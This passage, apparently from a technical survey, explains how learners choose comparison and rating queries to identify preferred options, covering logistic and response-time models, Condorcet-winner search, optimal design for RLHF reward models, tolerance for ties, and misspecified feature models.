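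After N answers to the same question, the variance of the estimate of m is about 1/(N·p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing A. Each answer therefore provides p(1 − p) of information about m.

| Strength of preference (m) | Chance of choosing the favourite | Information in one answer | Answers that equal one answer at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
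| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

At a strength of 5, the person picks the less valued item only about once in 150 answers, so a hundred identical answers would do little to distinguish a strength of 5 from one of 8 or 20. The last row matches an example in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026). If values lie between −5 and 5, the least informative comparison has a strength of 10. The paper defines κ (kappa) as one divided by that comparison's information, so κ is about 22,000.

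The curve flattens at its ends, which makes the size of a strong preference hard to measure but not its direction. At a δ of 5 per cent, the lower bound for deciding which of two items is better falls from about 24 comparisons for a preference of strength 1 to about 5 for a preference of strength 3.

### Asking the question that decides

Suppose one mark in the food example equals one unit of strength. The apple is worth 6, the corn 5, the cherry 8 and the pear 3, and the robot has to choose between the apple and the corn. It needs to ask "apple or corn?" about 24 times, which is close to the 21 separate ratings from before and about five times the number of questions with numerical answers.

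If the robot can only compare each food with the pear, it needs about 300 comparisons to choose between the apple and the corn. Their strengths are 3 and 2, so the person prefers the apple to the pear 95 per cent of the time and the corn to the pear 88 per cent of the time, and the robot has to tell those two rates apart. Asking "cherry or pear?" is even less useful, because the answer is predictable and has no bearing on the choice.

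For the least-squares design, the matrix that records how the queries spread over the features was Σ wₓ·x·xᵀ. With comparisons, each term also carries the information in the answer:

A(w, θ) = Σ wₓ · pₓ(1 − pₓ) · x·xᵀ

A good comparison is close to a tie, so that pₓ(1 − pₓ) is large, and has an x that helps measure the deciding difference. These aims can conflict. If a guest values each unit of sweetness at 1, two bottles that differ by 0.1 in sweetness are almost tied, but comparing them once gives only 0.0025 units of information about the weight of sweetness. A difference of 1 gives 0.20, 2.4 gives the maximum of 0.44, and 8 gives 0.02 because the answer is nearly certain.

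Comparing bottles that trade one feature for another can achieve both aims. The guest from the earlier example values smokiness at 3 and sweetness at 1, so a bottle with one more unit of smokiness ties with one that has three more units of sweetness. The bottles are very different, yet the guest is equally likely to choose either, and the answer measures precisely how the guest trades smokiness for sweetness.

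The learner needs a rough estimate of θ to find such ties. Jun and colleagues (2021) adapted RAGE to logistic answers by re-estimating θ in each phase and using the estimate to weight the queries in the next design.

### Response times as a second signal

When an online shop shows products one at a time, to buy or skip, customers skip almost everything, so their choices barely distinguish a mild dislike from a strong one. But people decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li et al., 2024) uses response times as additional information, which requires no extra effort from the person.

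They relied on a diffusion model from psychology. While a person compares A with B, their evidence starts at zero and drifts at speed m, with random noise pushing it up and down. They choose A when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has a higher barrier, and so decides more slowly and more consistently. The model gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2am))

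mean decision time = (a/m) · tanh(am), or a² at a tie

The choices alone thus follow the logistic model with strength 2am. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(am). Dividing by the mean decision time gives

m/a = average choice / mean decision time

The learner computes this ratio for each question and fits a weight vector to the ratios by least squares. The fitted vector estimates θ/a, which ranks the options in the same order as θ.

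The table shows the model's predictions for a barrier of 1. The last two columns use the same scale, on which the information available when the decision time is included equals the mean decision time.

| Strength (m) | Chance of choosing the favourite | Information from the choice alone | Information with the decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.76 |
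| 2 | 98.2% | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.001 | 0.25 |

As preference strength rises from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change, but the decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.25 seconds. A quick answer still gives the learner less information than a slow one, but it takes less of the person's time. The guarantee that Li and colleagues proved is weaker than the figures in the last column, because it assigns every question the smallest mean decision time among the questions asked. The theory therefore doesn't show that response times help when preferences are weak. In simulations with weak preferences, they added little and did no harm.

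Li and colleagues then used the estimate for best-arm identification with a fixed budget of time instead of a fixed number of questions. The learner splits the time into equal phases, with a small reserve to avoid overspending. In each phase, it

1. computes the XY design for the options that remain;
2. draws questions at random in those shares until the phase's time runs out;
3. estimates θ/a from the choices and decision times;
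4. keeps a fixed fraction of the options, such as the best half, and drops the rest.

It draws the questions at random because it can't know in advance how many answers will fit into the time.

They tested this on three data sets of food choices. In one, 42 people chose between gambles over two foods. In another, 31 people compared 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack, ten times each. In the third, 39 people chose between pairs of snacks. For each person, the researchers fitted the diffusion model and ran every method 300 times on simulated answers. Methods that used response times were consistently less likely to name the wrong option. The gain remained when the algorithm wasn't given the part of each response time spent reading the question and pressing the button.

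When learning from choices alone, a design that favours near-ties did worse than the plain XY design. Li and colleagues say this is because near-ties take longer to answer and the learner can't reliably find them without knowing θ. In their model, though, a near-tie still gives the most information per second, even from the choice alone, so the second reason seems more important.

The simulated people had realistic settings for caution and speed, but they followed exactly the model that the method assumes. The experiments therefore show that response times help if the model is right, but they can't show how much is lost when people get distracted, which Li and colleagues expect to be a problem in crowdsourced work.

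### Mixing scores and comparisons

When two items are nearly tied, comparisons are about as informative as ratings with a standard deviation of 1. N comparisons estimate the difference between the items with a variance of 4/N, the same as N ratings split evenly between them. When the items differ by 3, the variance from comparisons rises to about 22/N, so ratings are better. But if a person's ratings have a standard deviation of 2, comparisons near a tie have a quarter of the variance of ratings. A learner who can ask both kinds of question should choose based on how close the items are and how noisy the person's ratings are.

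*Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends Track-and-Stop to this setting. Scores and comparisons depend on the same θ, but each has its own curve and noise level. The learner combines all the answers in one likelihood, which gives an estimate of θ and a region of plausible values around it. At each step, it computes what share of its queries to give each single option and each pair to best measure the differences between the current best option and its rivals. It chooses queries to match these shares, as Track-and-Stop does, and stops when the current best option would be best under every θ in the region.

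The procedure is δ-correct, and as δ goes to zero, its number of queries is at most a constant times the product of log(1/δ) and a characteristic time. This time is larger than it could be because, unlike the gap-weighted allocation, it divides every difference by the smallest gap. Zeng and colleagues leave a fully optimal allocation to future work.

In tests with 2 to 12 features and a δ of 5 per cent, the mixed procedure stopped sooner than versions that used only scores or only comparisons, and sooner than the method of Jun and colleagues. A variant divides the information from each question by the question's cost. When one kind of question cost up to three times as much as the other, the variant asked more of the cheaper kind and lowered the total cost.

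All of these answers were synthetic, and the scores in the main tests were only yes or no. The method also assumes that scores and comparisons reflect the same preferences. If people rate a healthy snack higher but choose a sweet one, combining the two kinds of answer may invalidate the guarantee, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Do comparisons make learning slower overall?

In September 2026, Ben Yahmed and colleagues proved that, in the long run, learning from comparisons doesn't have to take vastly longer than learning from scores. Earlier guarantees for logistic comparisons had suggested that it could, because they often contained κ as a multiplier. The new result is about cumulative regret, which adds up the average shortfall of the two options shown in each comparison. It holds for general reward functions, not just weighted sums of features.

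The GINOP algorithm chooses the pair of options with the highest sum of estimated values plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. The bonus is zero for an option paired with itself, so early on the learner compares different options. As it learns, both options in the pair come close to the best one, and the comparison approaches a tie, where the information is 0.25 and κ no longer matters.

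With d features and T comparisons, the regret grows like d√T, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In this sense comparisons are as efficient as scores, but the regret guarantee also has a second term of order κ·d³. With ten features and values between −5 and 5, this term is about 22 million, and the first term, d√(T/0.25), doesn't reach that size until T is over a trillion. The formula omits constants, so the exact numbers mean little, but the theorem doesn't establish efficiency with a few thousand answers. GINOP still had lower regret than earlier methods in simulations over 2,000 rounds with 30 options.

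The theorem doesn't give the number of comparisons a learner needs to identify the best option with confidence, but part of the reasoning still applies. In best-arm identification, the remaining uncertainty is usually between close rivals, and comparing them directly gives informative answers. Large values of κ arise when the learner has to compare very unequal options.

### When the only assumption is that one option beats every other

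The logistic model gives every option a value, so preferences can't form a cycle. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) assumes only that one option, called the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others more than half the time. The remaining options may beat one another in any pattern.

Suppose people choose whisky A over B 51 per cent of the time and A over C 60 per cent of the time, but choose C over B 90 per cent of the time. These preferences don't fit the logistic model, under which the last two figures imply that A should beat B 93 per cent of the time. A is still the Condorcet winner, because it beats both B and C. Proving directly that A beats B takes at least 13,000 comparisons at a δ of 5 per cent. But B can't be the winner if it loses to anything, and showing that it loses to C takes about 7 comparisons.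 The learner can therefore identify A by ruling out B and C.

*Ranking-and-Selection with Multiple Correct Answers and Non-Answerable Estimates* (2026) explains that ruling out a rival, B, means excluding the alternative in which B beats every other option. In the lower-bound argument, B's win rate must rise to at least one half against every option it loses to, including C, for B to become the winner. One lopsided defeat to any option is therefore strong evidence against B.

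The learner doesn't know who beats B clearly, so it has to search. If s of the K options beat option i by a margin of at least Δ (0.4 for an option that wins 90 per cent of the time), finding one of them takes on the order of K/(sΔ²) comparisons. Confirming the defeat takes on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ² comparisons. Saad and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, their procedure needs as many comparisons as it takes to show that the winner beats every other option or to find and confirm a clear defeat for each of the others, whichever is fewer.

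For example, take 100 options where the winner beats every other by a margin of 0.05, and each of the others loses to five of the rest by 0.4. At a δ of 5 per cent, the direct route takes about 99 × 400 × 3.0, or 119,000, comparisons. The other route takes about 1,900 for confirmation and 12,700 for the search, roughly an eighth as many in total. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, including a logarithm raised to the sixth power, so the actual saving could be quite different.

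The procedure works in rounds and drops the lowest-scoring eighth of the options in each one. An option's score has two parts:

- The learner searches all the options for one that beats it clearly, and counts the estimated margin of that defeat. If it finds no defeat, this part is zero.
- The learner also estimates how the option does against its tougher remaining opponents, at a point between the worst eighth and the worst quarter of its results.

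The second part prevents a winner that is nearly tied with one rival from being dropped, because its results against the other options keep it above the cut. The learner starts with a small budget and doubles it until either the dropped options are all clearly losers or the last survivor has demonstrably beaten all the others.

Saad and colleagues also proved lower bounds showing that the extra comparisons needed for searching are unavoidable. In simulations with 64 options, their procedure used fewer comparisons than a recent method that relies on the winner's own margins. A 2016 method by Karnin, which also looks for strong opponents, was competitive with 64 options but fell far behind as the number grew to 900. Each method ran with a hand-chosen constant instead of the cautious one from its proof.

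Comparisons that leave out the winner save queries in this way only when some other option beats a rival more clearly than the winner does. In the logistic model, the winner is always every rival's strongest opponent, so comparing the winner directly with each rival is already optimal when options share no features. When options share features, comparisons between losers help for a different reason, since they give information about the same θ.

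### Choosing questions for language models

Developers of language models collect comparisons on a large scale. A person sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, then trains the language model to score well on it. Developers usually generate several answers per prompt and pick two at random to compare.

In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing the pairs by optimal design instead. They assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes for it. Their method computes the G-optimal design over all possible pairs of answers to the same prompt. The design is static, which suits labelling companies that return thousands of judgements in one batch, and the developer fits θ only once.

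They aim to minimize worst-prompt regret. The developer picks the answer with the highest estimated reward for each prompt, and the regret is the largest shortfall from the best available answer across all prompts. They rejected best-arm identification because the two best answers to a prompt can be arbitrarily close in reward, so identifying the better one can take arbitrarily many labels for almost no benefit.

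With d features and T comparisons, the regret is at most on the order of d/√T, and no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. But the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 17,000. With ten features, the upper bound doesn't fall below 1, half the largest possible regret, until about two million comparisons.

Scheid and colleagues also assume that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no preference has a strength above 2. Every comparison then gives at least 0.105 units of information, against 0.25 at a tie, and a design that ignores θ therefore loses little. With stronger preferences, such a design could use many labels on pairs where everyone gives the same answer.

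They also proved that if prompts arrive one at a time, in an order that may be as unhelpful as possible, and the learner must choose a pair for each as it arrives, no method can guarantee that the worst-prompt regret shrinks. Early prompts may provide no information about a later one. The static design avoids this problem because the learner has the whole pool of prompts before choosing any pairs.

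In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) let people rank several answers at a time. They use the Plackett–Luce model, in which the person picks each answer as the best with probability proportional to e^(value), then picks from the rest in the same way. With only two answers, this is the logistic model. For answers worth 2, 1 and 0, the person gives the correct ranking with probability 0.67 × 0.73, or 49 per cent. Their method finds an optimal design over whole lists, treating each list as a set of differences in value that the person reveals together.

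They tested it on 2,000 questions with five answers each and 2,000 with two. On the five-answer questions, their design matched the accuracy of the closest competitor using 150 rankings instead of 500. On the two-answer questions, it matched the accuracy of competitors using 300 comparisons instead of 1,000. The rankings and comparisons again came from a model fitted to the data.

The aim was to put every list in the right order, which is more than choosing the best answer requires. A list of five answers has ten pairwise differences, but only four involve the best answer. The reduction in queries comes from covering the features well, and a learner who only needs the best answers could in principle use even fewer.

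Work in 2025 and 2026 has relaxed the requirement to choose every question in advance and the assumption that all raters are alike. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' batched algorithm lets later comparisons depend on earlier answers. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) models each rater's competence, combines an existing set of comparisons with new learning, and bounds the simple regret of the resulting policy. Zeng and colleagues' mixed procedure would also let a developer buy ratings where comparisons are too one-sided.

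### When people don't follow the model

The main objection to these methods is that people's answers may not follow the logistic curve. The data fitted by Li and colleagues show one departure. Among the 42 people who chose between gambles, the barrier, which reflects how cautious a person is, ranged from 0.7 to 2.5. With a difference in value of 1, the least cautious person would choose the better option 81 per cent of the time and the most cautious 99 per cent. Most reward models pool answers from many raters, but a single curve fitted to both of these people would describe neither well. Psychologists who studied two of the three data sets also let the drift depend on where the person was looking, which a model based only on values leaves out.

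Small departures from the logistic model matter most when the learner relies on strong preferences. Suppose a person values the foods as before, except that the cherry is worth 8.5, and presses a random button in 4 per cent of answers. The robot has to choose between collecting the cherry and the pear, worth 11.5 together, and collecting the apple and the corn, worth 11 together. It compares each food with the pear and fits the logistic model. The cherry is really worth 5.5 more than the pear, the apple 3 more and the corn 2 more, but the random answers make these differences look like 3.7, 2.7 and 1.9. The apple and the corn therefore seem to be the better pair, so the robot wrongly chooses them, and more answers make it more confident in that choice.

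If the robot instead asks which of the two collections the person prefers, the random answers pull the result towards 50 per cent but can't push it past. The person picks the better collection 62 per cent of the time, so the robot chooses correctly. Asking the deciding question directly saves questions and gives some protection against a wrong curve. Saad and colleagues go furthest in this direction by using only which option wins more often, but their approach can't use shared features to learn about options that the learner hasn't compared.

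The experiments described here can't show how serious the problem is in practice, because they all used answers simulated from a model the tested method assumed. Testing these designs would take live answers from people, with the final choice checked against comparisons the learner never used.

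## When is the best option the wrong thing to look for?

Knowing which option is best is enough for someone who will choose once from a fixed list. Other uses of the answers call for a different target, and changing the target can greatly reduce the number of queries needed or make the task impossible.

The game behind the lower bound works for any target, because the opponent only has to make the learner's answer wrong. The table gives the characteristic times for the five whiskies, whose marks average 7.5, 7, 5, 4 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. For small δ, multiplying these times by log(1/δ) gives the least number of sips needed.

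| What the host wants to know | Characteristic time |
|---|---|
| Some bottle that averages at least 6 | 0.9 |
| Some bottle within 0.5 of the best | 8.4 |
| The best bottle's average, to within 0.5 | 10.4 |
| Which bottle is best | 33 |
| Every bottle within 1 of the best | 33 |
| Every bottle's average, to within 0.5 | 40 |
| The order of all five bottles | 44 |
| Every bottle within 0.5 of the best | infinite |

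In the second row, the host's answer is wrong only if some rival is more than 0.5 ahead, which adds 0.5 to every gap. Finding the full order takes only a third more sips than finding the best bottle, because the two bottles with the closest averages are also the top two. If the two worst bottles averaged 3.1 and 3, finding the best would take no longer, but ordering all five would have a characteristic time of about 830.

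To learn each bottle's average mark, the host ignores the gaps between averages and gives more sips only to bottles whose marks vary more. Pandey and Kumar (2026), in *Explore, Refine, then Commit*, study this goal with a fixed total number of samples. The learner doesn't know how noisy each option is, so it first samples every option, refines its estimates, and then commits to a division of the samples.

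The last row is infinite because the second bottle is exactly 0.5 behind the best, so the smallest change would put it outside the set. With a tolerance of 0.6 it would be inside by only 0.1, and the characteristic time would be over 800. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies this target for options with features. Its motivating example is drug discovery, where a compound slightly below the best may have fewer side effects or be easier to make. Its elimination algorithm matches its lower bound up to a logarithmic factor when each phase uses an XY design.

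### Why exact ties make the task impossible

Suppose bottles A and B tie for best, and the host's procedure is delta-correct. If B were ahead by any margin, however small, the host would name a different bottle with probability at most δ. If A were ahead, the same limit would apply to naming a bottle other than A. Within any fixed number of sips, marks from a tie are nearly indistinguishable from marks from a small enough lead, so both limits also hold for the tie. Any bottle the host names is either not A or not B, so the host names any bottle at all with probability at most 2δ. If δ is 5 per cent, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the host never stops pouring.

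Accepting any option within ε of the best removes the problem. If A and B are tied, naming A would be wrong only if B were more than ε better, and the host can rule that out. In the earlier example with 100 options, if two were tied for best and the other 98 were 0.5 behind, the characteristic time would be infinite, but setting ε to 0.1 reduces it to about 1,350.

It also helps the host to know that exactly two bottles share the top average. A can then be a wrong answer only if B ties for the top with a third bottle, and low marks for the others soon rule that out. If two bottles come from the same cask, the host can treat them as one option.

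A tolerance creates a difficulty because several answers may now be right. If three bottles tie, confirming A requires sipping A most, and confirming B requires sipping B most. Ordinary Track-and-Stop may keep switching between these plans, and the resulting mix of sips suits neither. Sticky Track-and-Stop, from *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers* (2019), puts the possible answers in a fixed order. It pursues the first one that, given the marks so far, could still be the easiest to confirm, and switches only when the marks rule that out. This reaches the lowest possible number of queries as δ goes to zero. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2025) added guarantees that hold at any fixed δ.

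Ties do no harm when the target is the value of the best option. Osogami, Honda and Komiyama, in *Optimal Estimation of the Best Mean in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give an algorithm that matches the lower bound for this target, including the constant, as δ goes to zero. Nguyen, Barrett and Jun (2025), in *HAVER*, found that when many options are near the best, their estimate is even more accurate than that of an oracle that knows which option is best and reports its average, because the learner can pool the answers about the near-best options. Reporting the highest observed average doesn't give this advantage.

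### Settling for one option that is good enough

Someone with a clear standard can look for any option that meets it. In this problem, called 1-identification, the learner names one option whose value is above a known threshold, or reports that there is none. The learner could instead treat the threshold as an extra option and run best-arm identification, but that would waste queries comparing good options with one another.

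Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, split the number of queries into a part for confirming a good option and a part for finding one. Let m be the number of options above the threshold. For some j from 1 to m, the learner aims for any of the j best. If the j-th best is Δ above the threshold, confirming it takes on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ² queries. Finding it takes on the order of

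H(j) = (1/j) · Σ 1/max(distance from the j-th best option, distance from the threshold)²

where the sum runs over all the options. Dividing by j reflects the fact that the more options are acceptable, the sooner the search comes across one. The learner's total is the smallest sum of the two parts over all choices of j.

Suppose a learner needs any option worth more than 0.5 and has 100 to choose from, each with unit noise. If one option is worth 0.75 and the rest 0.25, H(1), which measures the length of the search, is 412. If ten are worth 0.75, H(10) is 52, so the search is about an eighth as long, even though the tie makes it impossible to identify a single best option. If all 100 are worth 0.25, the learner has to rule out each one separately, which takes 100 times as many queries as confirming a single option at 0.75 when the allowed error probability δ is small.

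Li and Cheung proved a lower bound of this form for δ below one in 100 million, and gave an algorithm that matches it up to powers of the logarithms of the number of options and of 1/Δ. Those powers can be large, since the fourth power of log 100 is about 450. The earlier guarantee for Sticky Track-and-Stop has a worse term, n²/Δ⁴, which is 2.6 million for these 100 options.

### Putting every pair in the right order

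Developers of language models use a reward model to score many answers, not just to pick one. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore argue that finding the best answer is the wrong target. Suppose a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 and answer 2 to answer 3. A model that ranks answer 1 first but reverses the other two would still pass a test that checks only the best answer. Zhao and Jun instead require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward model predicts the preferred answer in every pair in a given pool.

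Each pair has a difference in features, x, and the person chooses by the logistic model with strength x·θ. The learner needs only the sign of x·θ, but for all the pairs. A G-optimal design queries the pairs whose strengths are least certain. Zhao and Jun point out that a strength of 2 ± 1.5 already has a known sign, whereas a strength of 0.1 ± 0.4 doesn't, even though its margin of error is smaller. Their ideal design therefore divides each pair's variance by its squared distance from a tie:

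ρ* = min over w, max over all pairs x, of v(x)/(x·θ)²

where v(x) includes the information in each comparison. This is the gap-weighted formula for the best option, except that the maximum covers every pair and not just the pairs that include the best option.

The algorithm starts with a batch of labels from a G-optimal design to get a rough estimate of θ. It then works in rounds, as RAGE does, and drops each pair once its estimated strength is clearly above or below zero. Finally, it repeats all the queries from these rounds and fits the reward model only to the new answers. This is necessary because the margins of error don't hold for queries chosen in response to earlier answers. RAGE can skip this step because it returns an option rather than a model.

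### What ordering costs in theory

The leading term in Zhao and Jun's guarantee is proportional to ρ*, times logarithmic factors. They also proved that any delta-correct procedure needs at least 8κρ*·log(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average, where κ is the information from the comparison with the strongest preference in the pool. The proof takes the pair that is hardest to settle and changes θ just enough to reverse its order. If the strongest preference is 1, 8κ is about 1.6, so ρ* gives the right order of growth. If it is 5, 8κ is only about 0.05, and the gap between the bounds is wide.

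The guarantee also has terms that don't shrink when the pairs are easy. For 100 pairs with 15 features, strengths up to 1 and a δ of 5 per cent, the formula for the first batch alone gives about 6.5 million labels, while Zhao and Jun's practical version uses 75.

They also propose a greedy rule that needs no optimization. It always queries the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated strength|

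The value is 0.3 for a strength of 0.1 ± 0.4 and −0.5 for a strength of 2 ± 1.5. Zhao and Jun analyse the greedy rule on one example, in which each of d pairs depends on its own feature and every pair has strength 1 except one, which has a small strength ε. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors, while a rule that uses only margins of error needs d/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the relative numbers are about 900 and 51,000. Zhao and Jun give no general guarantee for the greedy rule.

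### Tests on recorded human choices

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data set, in which people chose between two answers. The reward was a weighted sum of features from a small, fixed language model, Gemma 2. The learner selected 50 pairs at a time, received the recorded choices, and refitted the weights. Over 50 runs with different splits of the data, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices better than five other methods.

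D-optimal design, which aims to reduce the overall uncertainty about θ, did well early and then stopped improving. Uncertainty sampling, which queries the pairs that look closest to a tie, started slowly but nearly caught up. The greedy rule's score combines the two signals. Because the labels came from people, this is a stronger test than simulated answers, but each pair had only one recorded choice, so the learner could not query the same pair twice.

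In a second test, the reward model picked the best of eight answers by another language model to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two large reward models judged the picks. On average, the greedy rule beat all five other methods with both judges and at all three label budgets. Its lead was largest over selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first uncertain one, and smaller over D-optimal design. Some of the confidence intervals included zero. This test measures only the choice of the best answer, so it doesn't show that ordering the others was useful.

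A synthetic test of the round-based design used 100 pairs and 15 features. Sixty pairs had strengths between 0.61 and 1, and the other 40 had strengths between 0.045 and 0.09. The design had settled more pairs than any other method after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest. It used its labels on the 40 near-ties, which all shared one direction, and left the other directions poorly measured.

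### Is the whole order worth its price?

In Zhao and Jun's formal setting, each prompt has two answers, so ordering every pair is the same as finding the best answer to every prompt. The two goals differ only when a prompt has three or more answers. Suppose three answers to a prompt are worth 2, 0.1 and 0 and share no features. At a δ of 5 per cent, showing that the first beats the other two takes at least about 17 comparisons, and ordering the other two takes at least 2,100 more. Scheid and colleagues rejected best-arm identification because of near-ties at the top, and ordering every pair extends this problem to near-ties anywhere. Zhao and Jun assume no exact ties. A developer could avoid the extra comparisons by stopping at a chosen precision and leaving the closest pairs unordered.

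The argument for ordering is stronger when a language model trains on the scores. Early in training it may never produce the best answer, so the reward model has to distinguish between mediocre answers to guide its improvement. But the order alone may not be enough. Whether a model that always gives the second-best answer is better than one that gives the best half the time and the worst otherwise depends on how large the differences between the answers are. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained on it.

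### When the options change

The food-collecting robot had to choose between an apple and some corn, so the focused plan never asked about the pear. Suppose someone then moves a wall, and the robot has to choose between the apple and the pear. With 40 ratings and a noise level of 1, the variance of each estimated difference depends on how the robot divided them:

| Ratings of apple, corn, cherry and pear | Variance of apple minus corn | Variance of apple minus pear |
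|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 0, 0 | 0.10 | unlimited |
| 18, 18, 2, 2 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The focused plan gives no information about the new choice. A prior belief limits the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. If the robot assumes that every food is worth about 5 with a standard deviation of 3, the focused plan leaves a variance of about 9 in the difference between the apple's value and the pear's, 45 times the variance under the even plan.

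The middle row is a compromise that raises the variance of the original difference by only a ninth. With it, the true difference of 3 between the apple and the pear is four standard errors.

This matters less if the person will still be there to answer. The robot can then ask for one rating of the pear when the new choice comes up. That is enough to meet the lower bound at a δ of 5 per cent, and the focused plan saves questions even counting that one. If the answers have to last, as with a reward model that a developer trains once and reuses, the robot should include the differences between likely future options in its design from the start.

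### Limits that carry over to new tasks

Preferences can be easier to reuse in new scenarios as a limit than as a penalty on the reward, as in the driving experiment of Lindner and colleagues. When the car had to pull over to the right, the original penalty was so strong that the car didn't pull over. When three vehicles blocked the road, the same penalty was too weak, and the car tried to drive through them to keep its speed. The car with the limit stopped before the blockage.

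The penalty weight sets the trade-off between making progress on the task and breaking the rules, so it depends on how much reward the task offers. The limit describes only the rules. Getting too close to another car had a weight of 0.8 and leaving the lane had a weight of 0.05, and these weights mean the same thing whatever the car is trying to do.

However, this experiment used the true constraint weights, not weights estimated from answers, so it shows that limits carry over better than penalties when the system knows them. ACOL, the algorithm that learned the limit, queries only controllers that could still be the answer in one scenario. The controllers that matter in another scenario may depend on weights that ACOL never estimated precisely, so the learned limit may still carry over poorly when the set of options changes.

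### When the features are wrong

A focused design also relies heavily on the feature model. Réda, Tirinzoni and Degenne (2021), in *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification*, let each option's value differ from the weighted sum of its features by up to a fixed amount. They look for the m best options, which includes finding the single best when m = 1.

In the earlier example of the expensive bottles P and Q, five sips of a cheap sweet whisky could show which is better. If every whisky's value may differ from the model by 0.01, the lower bound rises to about nine sips. If it may differ by 0.05, the errors in P and Q together can cancel the gap of 0.1, and no number of sips of the cheap whisky will show which is better. The host must then taste P and Q themselves, which takes about 2,100 sips.

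Réda and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Once the allowed error passes a certain size, which is at most the difference between the best and worst values, the lower bound is the same as if the options had no features. They also proved that a learner can't work out the size of the error while querying and use fewer queries when it is small. A procedure that is delta-correct for errors up to 0.05 has to allow for them even when the guest follows the model perfectly, so the learner has to set the allowance in advance.

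If the allowance for departures from the linear model is set too low, the learner can be wrong in almost every run. In one test by Réda and colleagues, the learner had to find the best three of ten options, one of which differed from the linear model by 5. LinGapE, which assumes that the model is exact, returned a wrong set in 96 per cent of runs, although δ, the permitted error rate, was 5 per cent. With a more cautious stopping threshold, it was wrong in every run. A method that ignores features was always right but needed many more queries. Réda and colleagues' algorithm, MISLID, uses the features only as far as the stated allowance permits, and it handled both this problem and an exactly linear one.

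In two tests based on real data, the result depended on how the model's error compared with the gap the learner had to resolve. For ten epilepsy drugs the error was 0.02 and the gap 0.06, and the methods that used features needed about a tenth as many queries as the one that didn't. For 103 music artists the error was 0.21 and the gap 0.02, so LinGapE's guarantee no longer held, and the method without features was too slow to be practical.

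When the model's error is larger than the gap between the top two options, a learner who relies on the features has to settle for an option close to the best. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), such a learner can guarantee an option within about √d times the model's error of the best, where d is the number of features. With 25 features and an error of 0.1, the chosen option could be up to about 0.5 worse than the best.

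A focused design also makes such errors hard to notice. If every sip is of the same sweet whisky, the marks fit the linear model whatever the guest thinks of P and Q. Ten sips each of P and Q would give an estimate of their difference with a standard error of 0.45. That is far too imprecise to detect a gap of 0.1, but it would probably be enough to show whether the guest dislikes sweetness in smoky whisky so much that they rate P a full mark or more below Q.
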